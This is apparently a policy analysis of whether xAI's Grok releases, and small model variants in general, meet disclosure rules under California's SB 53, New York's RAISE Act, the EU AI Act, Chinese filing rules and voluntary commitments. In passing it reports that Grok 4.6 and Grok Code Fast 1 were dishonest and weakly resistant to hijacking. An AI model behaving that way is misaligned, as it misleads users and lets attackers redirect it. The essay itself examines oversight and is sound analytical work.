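1. Grok 4.5's training took more than 10²⁶ operations. xAI hasn't published a figure. It calls its Grok models "frontier AI models" in its framework, and Grok 4.5 competed with the strongest models available, so this is likely but not certain.
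2. The model was new or substantially modified. This is hard to dispute, since SpaceXAI calls it "the initial release of the newest family of models" in the card.
3. xAI deployed it on 8 July. Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, reports that xAI and Cursor introduced the model that Wednesday, and customers could use it the same day. The earlier beta test that PYMNTS mentions may not count, because SB 53 exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model.
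4. Nothing else on xAI's website met the requirement that day. xAI did prepare a summary of Grok 4.5's training data dated 8 July, but it contains no risk assessments. Forkast reported at the time that xAI had released the model without safety benchmarks.
5. xAI's group had more than $500 million in revenue in 2025. This matters only for the risk results, and it is very likely true because SpaceX's revenue should count.

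If the first condition holds, the six-day delay looks like a breach. xAI may well have finished the tests before launch, but SB 53 has no grace period.

The first version of the card also omits some required details: the release date, the supported languages, and whether outside evaluators took part in the risk assessments. xAI had listed languages in the Grok 4.20 card three months earlier, along with types of output and intended uses.

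Other gaps would be harder for xAI to defend. The Grok 4.20 card came 28 days after the model reached the API, and no card for Grok 4.3 has turned up. If xAI gave Microsoft a Grok 4.3 card without publishing it, that wouldn't be enough, because the developer must post the report "clearly and conspicuously" on its own website. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 also has no known safety report. In each case, whether the developer had to publish a report depends on how much computing it used and, for an update, on whether the change was substantial.

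There is no known public finding by a court or the California Attorney General that xAI broke SB 53. In September 2026, the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) mentioned that the state was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The lawsuit that followed, announced in the office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, a different issue from publishing a model card late.

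### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it didn't apply to any of these launches. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The amendment brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53. IRMI, an insurance publisher, gives the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports the same $500 million revenue test, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A small model that is not covered by California's law will therefore usually not be covered by New York's either. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

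### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. For the basic duties, the European Commission's guidelines use a rough cut-off of 10²³, which is low enough to include models that run on a phone. If Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B on all 36 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives about 1.3 × 10²³ operations. Models released under a free and open licence are exempt from the technical documentation unless they pose systemic risk, but their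 developers must still publish the training-data summary.

These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while models already on sale then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the guidelines, a variant often counts as part of an existing model. Everything a provider develops from the same large initial training run is legally one model, which can include a coding edition or a dated update. A company that modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing that went into the original, and hardly anyone who fine-tunes or quantises an open model uses that much.

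Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went beyond the Act. Amazon and Microsoft signed the whole code, but the Commission's first list of signatories did not include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign, and they must show compliance in some other way.

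The code deals with variants in more detail than any other rule here. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time they release it. They must update the report when they have good reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use can be reasons. If a signatory makes such a change on purpose, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the changed model. This requirement could cover a multi-agent mode or a higher reasoning setting, which California's wording may not.

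A developer can skip some of this work if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed a full assessment. There are three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm.
- The model scores no higher on quick benchmarks of the relevant abilities, apart from negligible differences.
- It has no known differences in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could increase the risk.

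This version of the carry-over argument is sound because it requires a measurement and covers more than capability. Grok Code Fast 1 might well have met the second condition, but the third would have required xAI to explain why the model's dishonesty and weak resistance to hijacking didn't increase the risk.

The code's biggest weakness is how little it requires developers to publish. Signatories send their full reports to the AI Office. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they don't have to publish one for a "similarly safe" model. A customer choosing a cheap variant may therefore find no summary, even if the developer complied fully with the code.

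### How xAI registered Grok 4.6

The EU's training-data summaries show how a company classifies its own variants. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, identifies the Grok 4.5 summary as xAI's first. In it, SpaceXAI lists no earlier model that Grok 4.5 depends on and gives 14 July 2026 as the date the model went on the EU market. The model card has the same date, six days after the model became available to American customers.

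On 12 August, the day Grok 4.6 launched, SpaceXAI updated that summary instead of writing a new one. The title still refers to Grok 4.5, but the summary now gives the model name as "Grok 4.6 (fine-tuning of Grok 4.5)". According to the update, Grok 4.6 started from a Grok 4.5 checkpoint and was trained further on data that included anonymised records of work in Cursor. The same day, SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) presented it as a flagship release.

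A fine-tuned model can be a company's best product, and the EU's guidelines still let xAI treat it as a continuation of the old one. But the legal label is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changed. Grok 4.6 refused more biology requests than Grok 4.5 and was also more dishonest. xAI published both results in a model card, though the training-data summary didn't require any testing.

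xAI registered one of its voice models differently. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026) covers Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 in a separate document and lists no model that it depends on. It is the kind of variant that a reader might assume was Grok with a voice added.

The dependencies field also leaves out some relationships between models. In the August update, xAI names Grok 4.3 among the models it uses to generate artificial training data. Grok 4.5 may therefore have learned partly from the outputs of Grok 4.3, which has no known safety results, even though Grok 4.5's entry shows no dependency.

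It is unclear why xAI published no summary before July 2026, since it had launched Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 after the duty began. xAI might argue that these were continuations of Grok 4, which was on sale before August 2025 and so doesn't need a summary until 2027. This would be easier to argue for Grok 4 Fast than for Grok 4.1. In a disclosure under AB 2013, xAI gives September 2024 as the approximate start of training for Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast, but May 2025 for Grok 4.1.

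### What companies must file in China

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public there to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. The rules don't cover companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so posting a small model's weights on Hugging Face doesn't seem to require a filing by itself, but putting the same model in a popular chatbot would.

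Under 2024 guidance for the assessment, companies should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. To pass, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample, refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and refuse no more than 5% of harmless ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) lists DeepSeek among the organisations that drafted the related national standard. The institute notes that the standard is voluntary and doesn't mention frontier AI risks, so a model could pass without any test of whether it helps with biological weapons.

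The government publishes lists of the services that have passed, giving the company, the model's name, and the filing's date and number, but no scores. The names can be broad. For example, Alibaba's original entry is for Tongyi Qianwen, the Chinese name for Qwen, with no size or version. An app built on another company's registered model goes through a lighter procedure and must display that model's name and filing number.

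DeepSeek and Alibaba may therefore have given regulators refusal rates that are missing from their models' public documents. Publishing these rates would take little effort, but they would describe the service with its filters rather than the weights that people download.

### Voluntary commitments

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. NVIDIA joined later. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign, though DeepSeek and Alibaba joined a separate set of Chinese industry commitments in December 2024.

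The Seoul signatories promised to assess severe risks before deploying a frontier model or system, to set thresholds for risks they would not accept, and to be open about how they did this. "Frontier" means models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, which excludes most small and fast editions. The commitments also cover systems, so they apply to a multi-agent edition of a flagship. But signatories can withhold sensitive commercial information and have no deadline for publishing results. Z.ai also promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but that December it was still missing from METR's list of companies with such policies.

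xAI makes a more specific promise on its website to publish a detailed card for each frontier model. The missing card for Grok 4.3 appears to break this promise, even if it breaks no law.

The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. These terms apply to companies rather than individual models, so how much they help with variants depends on what the auditors examine. Auditors might never notice that one Grok model has no card if they check only SpaceX's procedures, but they would find the gap quickly if they asked for a list of every model on sale, with its test results.

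### Should small variants be exempt?

| Rule | Small or distilled models | Fast or coding editions | Open weights | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only above 10²⁶ operations | If the original model is covered and the change is substantial | Covered above the threshold | A report; risk results from large developers only |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same threshold | Similar to SB 53 | Same threshold | Similar to SB 53 |
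| EU AI Act and code | Basic duties from about 10²³ operations | Often part of the original model; new assessment if risk may rise | Partly exempt below 10²⁵ operations | Training-data summary; sometimes a risk summary |
| Chinese filing rules | If in a public service | If in a public service | Not for the download alone | Names and filing numbers |
| Seoul commitments | Rarely | If at the frontier | If at the frontier | Left largely to the company |
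| White House Accord | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Laws about catastrophes can reasonably exempt small variants. A model with little dangerous knowledge is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, and a full assessment can cost more than building a small model. Lawmakers in California wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a rule that covered every modified copy would mostly apply to hobbyists.

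That case doesn't extend to honesty, jailbreaks and hijacking, where small changes can make a model much worse. California doesn't require developers' reports to cover most of this even for flagships, so removing the exemption for small models would add little by itself. A better rule would require large developers to write a short addendum on each variant they sell, with a few quick behavioural tests, and would exempt individuals who share modified copies.

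SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The legislature also acknowledged in the act that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further laws. OpenAI now wants stricter rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.
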